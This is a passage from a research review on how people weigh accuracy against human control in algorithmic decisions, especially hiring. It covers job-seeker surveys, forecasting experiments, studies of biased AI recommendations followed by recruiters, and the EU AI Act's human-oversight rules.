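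As the error rate rose, the demand for a human held steady and then, if anything, weakened a little. A human added 28.5 points at a 10% error rate, 28.9 points at 20% and 23.9 points at 30%.

Even the smaller effect of including a human at a 30% error rate may come from how it was measured. The published averages imply that at a 10% error rate, respondents chose about 74% of the systems with a human and 45% of those without. At 30%, they chose about 44% and 20%. The gap in percentage points is smaller at 30%, but a system that people rarely choose has less room to lose support. Including a human roughly tripled the odds of a system being chosen (the chance of choosing it divided by the chance of not choosing it) at both error rates. When Wang and colleagues analyzed the odds, the change in the human's effect was not statistically significant. They conclude that the result does not show that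 a human loses value as errors rise.

Wang and colleagues found no significant change for the other features, but a small or noisy study can easily miss a real change, so they also ran an equivalence test. They decided in advance that any change of less than 5 points would be negligible, then checked whether the whole 90% interval for each feature lay within 5 points of zero. Appeal, the opt-out and the bias audit passed, as did explanation, which they analysed separately. Human involvement failed because its interval extended to −6.7.

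The effect of an appeal on support barely changed as the error rate rose, which is surprising if people want appeals in order to correct mistakes. Suppose a re-review reverses half of all wrongful rejections. It would help 5 in every 100 qualified applicants when the system wrongly rejects 10% of them, and 15 in 100 when it wrongly rejects 30%. Each percentage point of error lowered support for a system by about 1.4 points, so correcting those ten additional errors should have increased the effect of an appeal by about 14 points.

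People could still want appeals for their results. The table didn't show how often appeals succeeded, and respondents may have assumed the stated error rate already accounted for them. Wang and colleagues point out that respondents may also have doubted that a company with a poor system would run a good appeal process. Or they may have thought that a company that allows appeals must have a better system than the error rate suggested.

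Another comparison, which Wang and colleagues had not planned, supports the same conclusion. Respondents preferred AI that only makes suggestions over AI that screens applications first by 3 points, and the margin was about the same at every error rate. Someone who wants a human to catch the AI's mistakes should prefer suggestions more strongly as mistakes become more common, because when AI screens first, the human never sees the applications it rejects.

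### Procedural justice

Psychologists who study procedural justice, the fairness of how a decision is made, have long disagreed about why people care about it. Some think people want a say because it gives them some control over the result. Others think people value a fair procedure, even when it doesn't change the decision, because it shows that those in authority respect them and take them seriously. Wang and colleagues cite research by Lind and others which found that people judged a decision fairer when they could give their views, even when it was too late to change anything.

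The second account explains why job seekers valued an appeal as much at a 10% error rate as at 30%. An applicant may want a person to consider her case before she is rejected, just as a defendant may want to speak in court even when the evidence is overwhelming. A more accurate formula would not give her that. But Wang and colleagues did not measure whether applicants felt respected, and they note that distrust of unaccountable systems would produce the same choices as concern for dignity.

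Some objections to automated decisions sound procedural but are partly about accuracy. For example, an applicant who took five years off to care for a parent may worry that an automated system cannot take account of her individual circumstances. She might mean that the system treats her as a number, or that it will underestimate her. Better performance in cases like hers would address only the second complaint.

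According to Wang and colleagues, earlier research found that rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who conducted it. An employer might therefore meet part of the demand for a human decision-maker by offering fast, serious reconsideration, though the job seekers still valued a human decision-maker much more than a right to appeal.

### Having the final say

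Wanting a human to decide is different from wanting to decide for oneself. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, separated the two by asking participants to choose between an algorithm and a human expert, and varying whether each would leave the participant with the final say. They ran three experiments with about 210 people in each. In two of them, the algorithm or expert would invest the participant's money, with an expected return of either 3% or 21%. In the third, it would pick a romantic date, with an accuracy of either 75% or 95%. Participants rated their preference from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

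The table shows how far the average answer moved towards the algorithm when the algorithm offered the better result or the final say.

| Experiment | Better result from the algorithm | Final say with the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined investment | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Investment of a real £1 | 2.0 | No significant effect |
| Imagined date | 1.3 | 1.7 |

The same features had similar effects when the human expert offered them. Participants showed no significant overall preference between the human and the algorithm in the investment experiments, and slightly preferred the human in dating.

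Schaap and colleagues conclude that people weigh control against results differently in different areas of life, and that a general aversion to algorithms describes their behavior poorly. The second conclusion is well supported for investment. The first is plausible, since few people would want to go on a date they could not refuse, but the experiments did not offer equal improvements across these areas. A return of 21% is seven times as high as one of 3%, while 95% accuracy is only moderately better than 75%. Control might have mattered more in the investment experiments if the returns had been 9% and 11%.

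The final say was also of little use to participants when real money was at stake. It let them withdraw from a £1 investment that they expected to be profitable, which few people would want to do. These participants were also customers choosing a service, unlike job applicants, who never have the final say.

### Explanations that people value and then give up

People may want a feature whatever the system's error rate and still be willing to trade it for accuracy. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) asked about both in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*. They called a system interpretable if someone could explain in non-technical terms how it reached its decisions. In one of their seven studies, 261 people rated how important interpretability was for systems that were 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% accurate. The systems made hiring decisions,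 allocated vaccines, sent help after a hurricane, reviewed insurance claims and assigned seats to standby passengers. The average rating was at least 3.72 out of 5 at every level of accuracy, and it fell only slightly as accuracy rose.

Participants in two further studies had to trade accuracy against explainability. They moved a slider between a completely accurate system that nobody could explain and a completely explainable one that was not at all accurate. On average they leaned towards accuracy, both in a group of 112 people and in a representative US sample of 1,344. They leaned further towards accuracy when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce, whereas people in the earlier studies cared more about explanations under those conditions. Stakes and scarcity made only a very small difference in the larger sample, where each person saw just one combination of the two.

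The slider made accuracy look attractive, because few people want a system that is "not at all accurate", however well someone can explain it. Nussberger and colleagues also told participants that a more accurate system makes fewer mistakes, and they acknowledge that this wording may have favoured accuracy. Still, the contrast between the ratings and the slider is a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask people to rate one good quality at a time, since people can call every quality important without having to choose between them.

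Job seekers valued the right of appeal equally at each error rate, but cutting wrongful rejections by about 11 percentage points had the same average effect on their choices as offering an appeal. An employer that removed appeals and cut wrongful rejections by more than that might have a more popular system, but some applicants would still have lost something they cared about for reasons other than accuracy.

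People may reach a different balance when they have time to think. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two citizens' juries in the UK, each with 18 members who spent five days considering AI systems that differed in accuracy and explainability. The jurors favoured accuracy in healthcare but valued explainability at least as much in the other two scenarios, partly because explanations can help people learn from a decision and improve their prospects. In hiring, for example, a rejected applicant who knows the reason can prepare better for the next job. Thirty-six people are too few to show what the public thinks, but the jurors had far more time to weigh the issue than survey respondents do.

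### A dispute about patients and medical AI

The most direct debate over whether better performance can make up for a dislike of algorithms concerns medicine. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge argued in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that patients reject medical AI because they fear it will neglect what is unique about them. Pezzo and Beckstead replied in a 2020 commentary that patients prefer AI to a human provider as long as the AI is better than the human. After Longoni and colleagues responded, Pezzo and Beckstead complained in a second article that researchers too often present algorithm aversion as "non-compensatory", meaning that better performance cannot make up for it.

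In decision research, a non-compensatory preference is one that no advantage can outweigh. A buyer who refuses any house without a garden, whatever the price, has a non-compensatory preference, while a buyer who would accept such a house for £20,000 less has a compensatory one. In the delegation rule, patients with a compensatory dislike of AI have a control premium that a sufficiently accurate AI could overcome, and those with a non-compensatory dislike have one that even a perfect AI could not. Patients can therefore resist an AI that is as good as a doctor and still choose one that is sufficiently better, so resistance at equal performance does not settle the dispute.

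The studies of loans, courts and hiring mostly support Pezzo and Beckstead's general point. In all of them, the average respondent favored the algorithm when its performance advantage was large enough. But averages cannot rule out a minority who would never accept it. In Bambauer and Risch's survey, up to a quarter of respondents kept a human with a high error rate when the algorithm's error rate was low, though some may just have stayed with the decision-maker they were given.

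The fear that Longoni and colleagues describe also makes it harder to win patients over with higher accuracy figures. Like an applicant with an unusual history, a patient may accept that the AI is right for 95% of people but think she is among the other 5%. Evidence of how accurate it is for patients like her might reassure her more than an increase in overall accuracy to 97%.

### Error rates that applicants rarely see

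Respondents in these experiments saw error rates that almost no real applicant has, since employers rarely learn how the people they rejected would have done. An employer could hire some of them anyway as a test, but few would want to. An applicant told that a company's system wrongly rejects only 10% of qualified people would therefore have good reason to ask how the company knows. The experiments show how people choose when they are given such a figure, and the survey by Bansak and Paulson suggests that even then their earlier beliefs affect the choice.

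Respondents also gave up nothing by choosing the features in the tables. A real appeal takes time and may fail, and a real human evaluation may mean waiting weeks for an answer. Respondents had to pick one of two systems, whereas a job seeker can apply elsewhere or may badly need this job. Job seekers in the experiment by Wang and colleagues rated the legitimacy of AI hiring 2.85 out of 5 on average, but their intention to apply to employers that use it 3.24. People who object to a system may still submit to it, so an employer that receives many applications cannot conclude that applicants approve of how it chooses.

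The tables also simplified the human's role. Job seekers read that a human would decide, but a recruiter with hundreds of applications to read may approve whatever the AI suggests. Wang and colleagues did not vary how closely the human reviewed applications, so their results don't show how many wrongful rejections job seekers would accept to have a human who only signs off on the result.

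## Experiments that let people keep part of the control

Job seekers strongly preferred hiring systems in which a human decides with help from AI, but their choices cannot show how that human would use the AI's suggestions. Other researchers have let people change an algorithm's output and measured whether having this option made them more willing to use the algorithm. Some also checked whether the changes improved the results.

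### Changing a forecast by two points

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to forecast US high school students' percentile ranks on a maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject and family background. They were told that a statistical model used the same facts and was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Before making 20 forecasts, they chose whether to use the model or rely on their own judgment. More accurate forecasts earned a larger bonus. The groups differed in how much participants who chose the model could change its forecasts.

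| Experiment | Changes allowed | Chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | None | 32% |
| Laboratory | Overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% |
| Laboratory | Change each forecast by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| Online, 816 people | None | 47% |
| Online | Change each forecast by up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| Online | Change each forecast by up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| Online | Change each forecast by up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

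People who could change a forecast by only 2 percentiles chose the model almost as often as those who could change it by 10. On average, participants who chose the model changed its forecasts by less than the limit, by 5.0 percentiles when the limit was 10 and by 1.3 when it was 2.

A change of 2 percentiles was worth very little money. Participants in the online experiment earned 20 cents for an average error between 15 and 20 percentiles. Moving every forecast 2 percentiles in the right direction would have reduced an average error of 17.5 to 15.5 at best, which still earned 20 cents. The right to adjust barely changed the model's accuracy, so under the delegation rule it must have worked mainly by reducing the control premium. About three in ten participants still turned the model down.

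In a third experiment, with 818 people, Dietvorst and colleagues assigned participants a method for their first ten forecasts. Those who could adjust the model were more satisfied with their method than those who had to accept its forecasts, even though they did not get better results. They were just as satisfied when adjustments were limited to 10 percentiles as when there was no limit. People who could adjust without limit made significantly larger errors than people who had to accept the model, and earned 18 cents on average instead of 19.

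Participants then learned how large their errors had been and chose a method for ten more forecasts. More than 80% in every group chose to use the model in some way, although they now knew that it made mistakes. Of those who had been able to adjust the model, 30% chose to use it without changes, compared with 12% of those who had not been able to. Having had some control may have made people more comfortable giving it up. But people who had to accept the model made no forecasts of their own, so they never saw how badly they would have done.

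The right to adjust also makes people more willing to use another person's forecasts. In a further experiment with about 2,000 people, letting them adjust forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who chose an algorithm's forecasts over their own from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose another person's forecasts over their own from 21% to 41%. People seem reluctant to commit to any judgment but their own, and being able to make small changes reduces that reluctance.

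### Replications and control over how a model works

An experiment with a different task also found that people were more likely to use a model if they could adjust its predictions. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time of day. When participants could not change the model's predictions, 51% chose to use it, compared with 74% when they could change each prediction by up to 50 bicycles.

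Half of the participants also saw graphs of how each fact, such as temperature, affected the model's prediction. The graphs had little effect on whether people used the model, with 64% of those who saw them choosing it and 60% of those who did not. Disclosing the equation in the hiring experiment by Dargnies and colleagues had no significant effect either. The bicycle rental study was too small to rule out a modest benefit from the graphs, and participants may have ignored them.

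Participants who had to use the model's predictions unchanged or not at all were off by 128 bicycles on average, because nearly half of them rejected the predictions. The average error was 110 for those who could make limited changes and 100 for those who saw every prediction and could change it freely. But the model's own average error was about 80, so most of the benefit came from seeing or using its predictions, and little from people's corrections. Of the 68 participants who beat the model, 67 had access to its predictions. Bohlen and colleagues take this as evidence that people can find and correct a model's mistakes. But some people would beat the model by luck if they made small random changes.

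*The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) compared letting people change a model's output with letting them influence how the model is built. Letting people choose the training algorithm, the procedure that fits a model to data, reduced aversion, but letting them change which facts the model used did not. People who controlled both the model's design and its output were no more willing to use it than people who controlled only one.

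It's hard to see why choosing a training algorithm should matter more than choosing the facts. Most people know whether a student's favourite subject seems relevant, but few could say which statistical procedure would work better. A general wish to influence the result would not predict this pattern. The published version, Cheng's *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, describes the replication of the original effect as only partly successful. The researchers recruited participants through two online platforms, Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, and reported difficulty reproducing results across them. The size of the effect may therefore depend on who takes part, but the successful replication with bicycle rentals makes it unlikely that the original result was a fluke.

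### More willingness, less accuracy

In these experiments, people who rejected the model usually used their own, much worse forecasts, so any rule that encourages people to use the model will appear to improve accuracy. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) removed this advantage by letting people choose between two equally good advisers.

Their 292 participants, mostly students at ETH Zurich, a technical university in Switzerland, made the same kind of maths forecasts. They chose between estimates from the statistical model and from another person. Sele and Chugunova selected human estimates that were within 2 percentiles of the model's, and told participants that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. One group had to submit the estimates unchanged, while the other could change them as much as they liked.

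| | Had to accept the estimates | Could change the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the algorithm over the human | 66% | 73% |
| Average error of final forecasts | 17.4 percentiles | 18.0 percentiles |
| Confidence in own forecasts, out of 100 | 41 | 48 |

Most participants preferred the algorithm even when they had no control over its output. Letting them change its estimates raised the algorithm's share of choices by 7 percentage points, a much smaller effect than in the experiments where the alternative was the participant's own judgment. The effect is also less certain than its reported significance level suggests, because each person chose four times and the reported level is about what one would get by treating all four choices as independent.

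People who could change the estimates were more confident in their forecasts. They changed 63% of the estimates, and the average change was 6.9 percentiles, counting unchanged estimates as zero. Overall, these changes made the forecasts slightly less accurate, by 0.6 percentiles.

Participants were also no more likely to change the worst estimates. Sele and Chugunova looked separately at estimates that were wrong by at least 26 percentiles. Participants changed 60% of these, compared with 64% of the better estimates. When they did change one, they moved it by 9.6 percentiles, compared with 11.3 for the better estimates.

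This failure is not very surprising, because participants had the same nine facts as the model, and nothing in those facts would reveal that a student had done unexpectedly badly. A recruiter who has interviewed a candidate may have information that a hiring formula lacks, so her corrections could be better. But a recruiter who only rereads the formula's inputs is in much the same position as the participants.

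Whether the estimates came from a person or the algorithm also made little difference. Sele and Chugunova wrote in a summary for a University of Oxford law blog that participants were less likely to adjust the algorithm's estimates than a person's. In the full article, however, they reported that participants were equally likely to adjust both, but changed the algorithm's by about 0.9 percentiles less when they did.

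### How often an overseer has to be right

For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to invite an applicant to an interview, overriding a wrong decision makes it right and overriding a right one makes it wrong. Suppose an overseer overrides a share $o$ of the algorithm's decisions, and the algorithm was wrong in a share $w$ of those cases. Then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = ow - o(1-w) = o(2w-1)$$

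A person who overrides an algorithm improves accuracy only if the algorithm was wrong in more than half of the cases she overrides. This is fairly easy if the algorithm is right 60% of the time, because 40% of its decisions are already wrong. If it is right 90% of the time, she has to find cases in which mistakes are more than five times as common as usual. Overriding a random tenth of its decisions would lower accuracy from 90% to 82%.

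A more accurate algorithm is therefore harder to improve by overseeing it, and recruiters may also try less hard when the AI is better, as research in the next section found. Overrides that reduce accuracy can still be worthwhile if they replace serious errors with minor ones. For example, an employer might interview a few more unsuitable applicants to avoid rejecting as many good ones.

People both reject good advice and accept bad advice. In an experiment reported in *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), members of the public and people at West Point, the US Military Academy, identified aircraft with AI advice. Both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, and this mistake was more common than accepting wrong advice. But in two experiments that Agudo, Liberal and colleagues reported in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), participants judged defendants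 with help from a supposed AI system, and incorrect help affected their judgments.

### Professionals who knew that the AI could discriminate

Employers and regulators often want a human overseer to prevent discrimination as well as ordinary mistakes. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested how oversight affects discrimination with 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

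The applicants were 528 members of the public who had added up numbers for five minutes and then decided how much of a loan to repay. Each professional picked one applicant from each of 12 pairs after seeing both applicants' gender, nationality, age, education, income and interview score. Personnel professionals earned more if the applicant they hired had solved more sums, and bankers earned more if their borrower had repaid more.

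About a third of the professionals worked alone. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest received them from a "generic" AI that used both, and it strongly favoured men and somewhat favoured Germans. Gaudeul and colleagues told this last group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not make professionals follow the discriminatory AI any less than the fair one, but they didn't follow either very much. Even when the AI graded one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, whichever version they had. Instead, they earned no more than the professionals who worked alone.

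Small shifts in individual choices still changed who got hired or funded. Professionals who worked alone tended to favour women. This tendency disappeared when they used the fair AI, and they favoured men when they used the generic AI. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians, and the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality. The overseers gave up most of the accuracy the AI offered and still adopted some of its discrimination.

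The experiment gave them a reason to do so, because it paid for performance and not for fairness. The researchers estimated that the hiring model that used gender and nationality was 91% accurate and the one that didn't was 85% accurate, but they did not test either model on separate data. A professional who followed the generic AI may have noticed the discrimination and put the bonus first. Real recruiters face similar pressure. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI.

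### Recommendations between equally good candidates

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) found in *No Thoughts Just AI* that people followed biased recommendations much more closely. In their University of Washington experiment, 528 US adults, recruited online, screened résumés for 16 occupations. Each list had two white men and two men from one other racial group, all with equally good résumés, and one clearly unqualified candidate. Participants had four minutes to choose three people to interview.

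Each participant screened one list without AI and three with recommendations from a simulated AI. The recommendations were neutral on one of these three lists, moderately biased on another and severely biased on the third. Wilson and colleagues based the moderate bias on the preferences of real language models. The table gives the results for well-paid occupations such as construction manager. Participants who chose well picked three of the four qualified candidates, so they had to pick either more white than non-white candidates or more non-white than white ones.

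| AI recommendations | AI favoured white candidates | Participants chose more white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias for non-white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Only white candidates recommended | 100% | 90% |
| Only non-white candidates recommended | 0% | 9% |

The 90% figure does not mean that 90% of the people chosen were white. Even a participant who followed the AI completely had to add one candidate it had not recommended. When the AI recommended only white candidates, a qualified white candidate still had about a 95% chance of an interview, compared with about 55% for an equally qualified non-white candidate.

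However, these participants had little reason to resist. They had to choose three of four equally good candidates, and the recommendation was a convenient way to decide whom to leave out. Each participant also saw only one list at each level of bias, which is too few to notice a pattern. The experiment shows that people don't correct a bias they have little chance of detecting, but not that they would follow the AI against clear evidence that another candidate was better. The professionals in Italy and Germany compared applicants who really differed, which may be one reason they followed the AI so much less.

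People were also poor judges of how much the AI had influenced them. Among participants who said its recommendations had not been important to them, choices shifted by an average of 49 percentage points when the severe bias went against common racial stereotypes, but by only 4 points when the bias matched them. Wilson and colleagues treat this analysis as exploratory, but it suggests that a recruiter can feel fully in control while the AI largely determines the shortlist.

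The University of Washington announced that bias dropped by 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, which in this case measured automatic associations between race and status. The evidence for this is weak because none of the specific comparisons behind the 13% was statistically significant, although the order of the tasks did change how choices differed between well-paid and poorly paid occupations.

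### What European law asks of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. Under Article 26, employers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not require a human to make every hiring decision. An older EU privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that significantly affect them.

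Under the original AI Act, these duties would apply to hiring systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest. Employers can't rely on the original date without checking whether the proposal became law.

Article 14 assumes that human oversight can prevent or reduce harm to people's rights, and supporters of oversight often add that it makes AI more acceptable. The experiments support the claim about acceptability for people who use the algorithm, but the evidence is mixed for job applicants. Many job seekers preferred systems that included a human, but some candidates in the experiment by Irlenbusch and colleagues stayed away even when a human and GPT evaluated them together.

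There is much less evidence that overseers improve decisions. Participants in Zurich made good estimates slightly worse, and neither the European professionals nor the US résumé screeners stopped an AI's bias from affecting who was chosen. But none of these experiments tested everything the Act requires. The professionals were warned about discrimination, which covered part of it, but they had no training in when to override the AI and no feedback on their decisions. Trained overseers with more time and information might do better.

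The Act also conflicts with the design that worked best in the forecasting experiments. In the second round of the experiment with 818 people, those who could change the model's forecasts by no more than 10 percentiles made smaller errors than those who could change them freely, and were no less satisfied with the arrangement. An employer could copy this design by letting recruiters change a candidate's score by only a few points. Recruiters would probably accept the formula more readily, and their changes could do little damage to its accuracy. But Article 14 requires that recruiters be able to correct a score they find to be badly wrong, and the limit would prevent them from doing so.

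## Evidence from employers and professional recruiters

An employer that lets recruiters overrule a hiring algorithm can later check whether this helped by comparing the people hired against the algorithm's recommendations with those it recommended. Professional recruiters also have years of practice and settled habits, which many participants in the experiments so far lacked.

### Managers who overruled a job test

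*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work, such as data entry and call centres. An algorithm used each applicant's answers to rate them green, yellow or red, from most to least promising. Managers saw the ratings but could still hire whomever they liked.

Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one in the same pool went unhired. Hiring one yellow applicant while three higher-rated green ones went unhired counted as three exceptions. They divided the total by the largest number of exceptions the manager could have made with that pool. Under this measure, a manager who hired yellow applicants because there were no green ones had an exception rate of zero.

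After the firms introduced the hiring test, new employees stayed about 15% longer. But when managers with similar applicant pools made more exceptions to the test's recommendations, the people they hired left sooner. If managers had overruled the test because they had additional information, their recruits should have stayed at least as long as those of managers who made fewer exceptions. Hoffman and colleagues also found that green (top-rated) applicants whom managers first passed over and later hired stayed longer than the yellow (middle-rated) applicants hired ahead of them.

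Nobody randomly assigned managers to make exceptions, so something else about the managers or their workplaces could explain part of the difference. The data also don't show why managers overruled the test. They may have been overconfident, like some of the managers in the paid experiments, or they may have cared about something other than how long people stayed. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), a more recent field experiment, found several cognitive biases in human recruiters' assessments of applicants but not in an AI's.

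### Recruiters with better and worse AI

The managers at the 15 firms all had the same kind of test, so their choices cannot show whether people overrule a better algorithm less often. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua randomly assigned professional recruiters AI of different quality. He expected a better AI could lead to worse decisions, because recruiters would stop checking its work.

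His argument rests on a simple model. Suppose that a recruiter dislikes the effort of checking an application carefully as much as she dislikes a 10% risk of a wrong decision, and that checking always reveals the right answer. She will then check whenever the AI's recommendation is less than 90% likely to be right. If every recommendation is 85% likely to be right, she checks them all and is always right. If a better AI raises that to 92%, she checks none of them and is right only 92% of the time.

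Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters at their usual hourly rates, which averaged about $40, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided which applicants were good enough at maths to interview. He had built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included a maths test, so he knew which decisions were right. The recruiters reviewed four applications alone and eight with their AI, learning after each whether they had been right. The remaining 32 counted towards the results.

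The instructions stated how accurate the AI was. In the table, the figure for each AI is the average for recruiters without one plus that AI's estimated effect. The table excludes 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| Stated accuracy of the AI | Followed the AI | Recruiter was right | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72% | 20 |
| About 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| About 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 |
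| Over 99% | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with the 75% accurate AI did better than those with the 85% accurate AI. But their shares of right decisions differed by only one percentage point, which was far from statistically significant. The evidence for a difference comes from a ten-point score that also rewarded recruiters for being confident when they were right, and even on that score the difference was only borderline significant. It is safer to say that raising the AI's accuracy from 75% to 85% did not detectably improve the recruiters' decisions.

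That result is still striking, but inattention is a poor explanation for it. A recruiter who accepted every recommendation from the 85% AI without thinking would have been right about 85% of the time. The recruiters who had this AI were right 74% of the time because they overruled about a quarter of its recommendations. By the formula in the previous section, overruling the AI would have helped only if it was wrong in more than half of those cases. The figures in the table imply that it was wrong in only about 30% of them.

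The model also assumes that a recruiter who makes an effort finds the right answer, but recruiters without AI were right only 72% of the time. When careful checking is less accurate than the AI, a recruiter who checks less may do better.

The evidence on effort is mixed too. Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI spent about as long on each application as those with no AI. Those with the 75% accurate AI spent ten seconds longer, so the weaker AI seems to have made people work harder, as Dell'Acqua predicted. But these recruiters didn't open significantly more sections of the applications.

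The table's figure of 53% for how often recruiters followed the weaker AI is hard to believe. If the recruiters and the AI were each right about 75% of the time but agreed on only 53% of applications, the recruiters must have caught nearly all of the AI's mistakes. That is unlikely for people who were right 72% of the time on their own, so the measure of following may not be simple agreement.

The recruiters with the nearly perfect AI had read that it was right in more than 99% of cases and had tried it eight times, yet they overruled 15% of its recommendations. They may have doubted the figure, or they may have felt that a recruiter who only approves recommendations isn't doing her job, which would be a control premium. Professional habit may also have contributed. This AI raised accuracy by 11 percentage points among recruiters who reported considerable experience and by 17 points among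 the rest, although Dell'Acqua does not report a test of that difference.

He suggests that employers may sometimes want a less accurate AI to keep recruiters attentive. These results favour using the 85% AI without a recruiter if an employer cares only about making the right decisions. If the employer must keep a recruiter involved, perhaps for legal reasons, the results suggest that paying for a better AI may achieve little unless recruiters also learn when to accept its advice.

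### Trusting one adviser and following another

The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study overruled good advice. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022) found in *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?* that recruiters also follow bad advice, even from a source they say they trust less.

One experiment involved 694 people in France who screened job applications as part of their work, about half with at least three years' experience. Each read an advertisement for a human resources manager and two résumés, one of which fitted the job better. Some participants received no advice. Others received a recommendation from either the head of a recruitment agency or predictive software. The recommendation favoured either the better or the weaker résumé. Participants then ranked the résumés and rated how far they trusted the advice.

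Recruiters trusted the human expert more, by 0.44 points on a nine-point scale. But the software had more influence when it was wrong:

| Advice | Ranked the weaker résumé first |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Human expert recommended the weaker résumé | 40% |
| Software recommended the weaker résumé | 55% |

The difference between the two kinds of bad advice was statistically significant, but it is less certain that recruiters follow software more in general. In Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux's analysis of the scores participants gave the résumés, the gap between the effects of good and bad advice looked larger for the software than for the human, but this difference was not significant.

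Participants could not know how accurate either adviser usually was, and the choice between the résumés was hard enough that more than a third got it wrong without advice. Some may have reasoned that the software had noticed something they had missed, which would be a sensible response to advice from an unfamiliar source. Of the participants, 63% had never used such a system. People who had used one trusted the software slightly less.

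Recruiters also reported about the same trust in either adviser whether the advice was good or bad. They apparently didn't recognise the bad advice as bad, which helps explain why they followed it. Rabinovitch and colleagues had found a similar gap between preference and use in the laboratory. An employer that asks recruiters whether they trust a new system may therefore learn little about how much it will change their shortlists.

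### An AI that asks the questions

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, in which an AI interviewed applicants but people made every hiring decision. It took place at PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that fills customer service jobs in the Philippines. The firm received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025. Of the 67,056 eligible ones, it randomly assigned about 60% to an AI voice agent called Anna, 20% to a human recruiter and 20% to a group of applicants who could choose between the two.

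Anna and the human recruiters followed the same interview guide. Applicants who completed the interview took a language and analytical test, and a recruiter then reviewed the interview and test scores before deciding whether to make an offer. The table compares everyone assigned to Anna with everyone assigned to a human, including those who didn't finish the process.

| Outcome | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
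|---|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| Started and stayed at least a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

The 12% rise therefore amounts to about one more offer for every hundred applicants. About 82% of those who started work were still employed a month later, whether or not the AI had interviewed them. The difference in the last row arises because AI interviews led more people to start work, not because those people were more likely to stay.

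This makes it unlikely that recruiters simply lowered their standards for applicants whom the AI had interviewed. If they had, more of the additional recruits should have failed to start or left early. In a later version of *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report no decline in the productivity of the people hired. Recruiters probably made the extra offers partly because the AI gave them more information. It covered an average of 6.8 of the 14 possible topics, compared with 5.5 for human interviewers.

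The experiment cannot show whether recruiters became better at telling good applicants from bad ones, because nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed. Staying for a month is also an undemanding measure of success, though an important one in an industry with very high turnover. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a 2026 review of AI recruitment systems, cautions that the results come from one provider, one labour market and one type of job.

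### Recruiters who mispredicted their own decisions

After the experiment, the firm asked its recruiters to guess the results, and 173 replied.

| Compared with human interviews, AI interviews would lead to | Lower | Equal | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of job offers | 36% | 49% | 15% |
| Retention | 48% | 39% | 13% |

Jabarian and Henkel describe their findings as contrary to these forecasts. That is fair for retention, which far more recruiters expected to worsen than to improve. It is less fair for offers, because recruiters most often expected no difference and only about a third expected fewer.

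The forecasts are odd because many of these recruiters had made the decisions they were predicting. Of the 173 recruiters, 98 had taken part in the experiment, and they had evaluated 82% of its applicants. Jabarian and Henkel found that among recruiters who had reviewed at least 25 applications with each kind of interview, 69% had made offers more often after AI interviews than after their own. A recruiter can evidently get good results from an AI's work without noticing. Recruiters also had a reason to be pessimistic, since 68% expected AI to have a major effect on them personally and only 12% expected the effect to be generally positive.

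Recruiters gave the AI's interviews higher scores than their own, but relied on those scores less. Among walk-in applicants, an interview score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 10-percentage-point higher chance of an offer when the recruiter had done the interview, and about 7 points when the AI had. After AI interviews, recruiters gave somewhat more weight to the language test.

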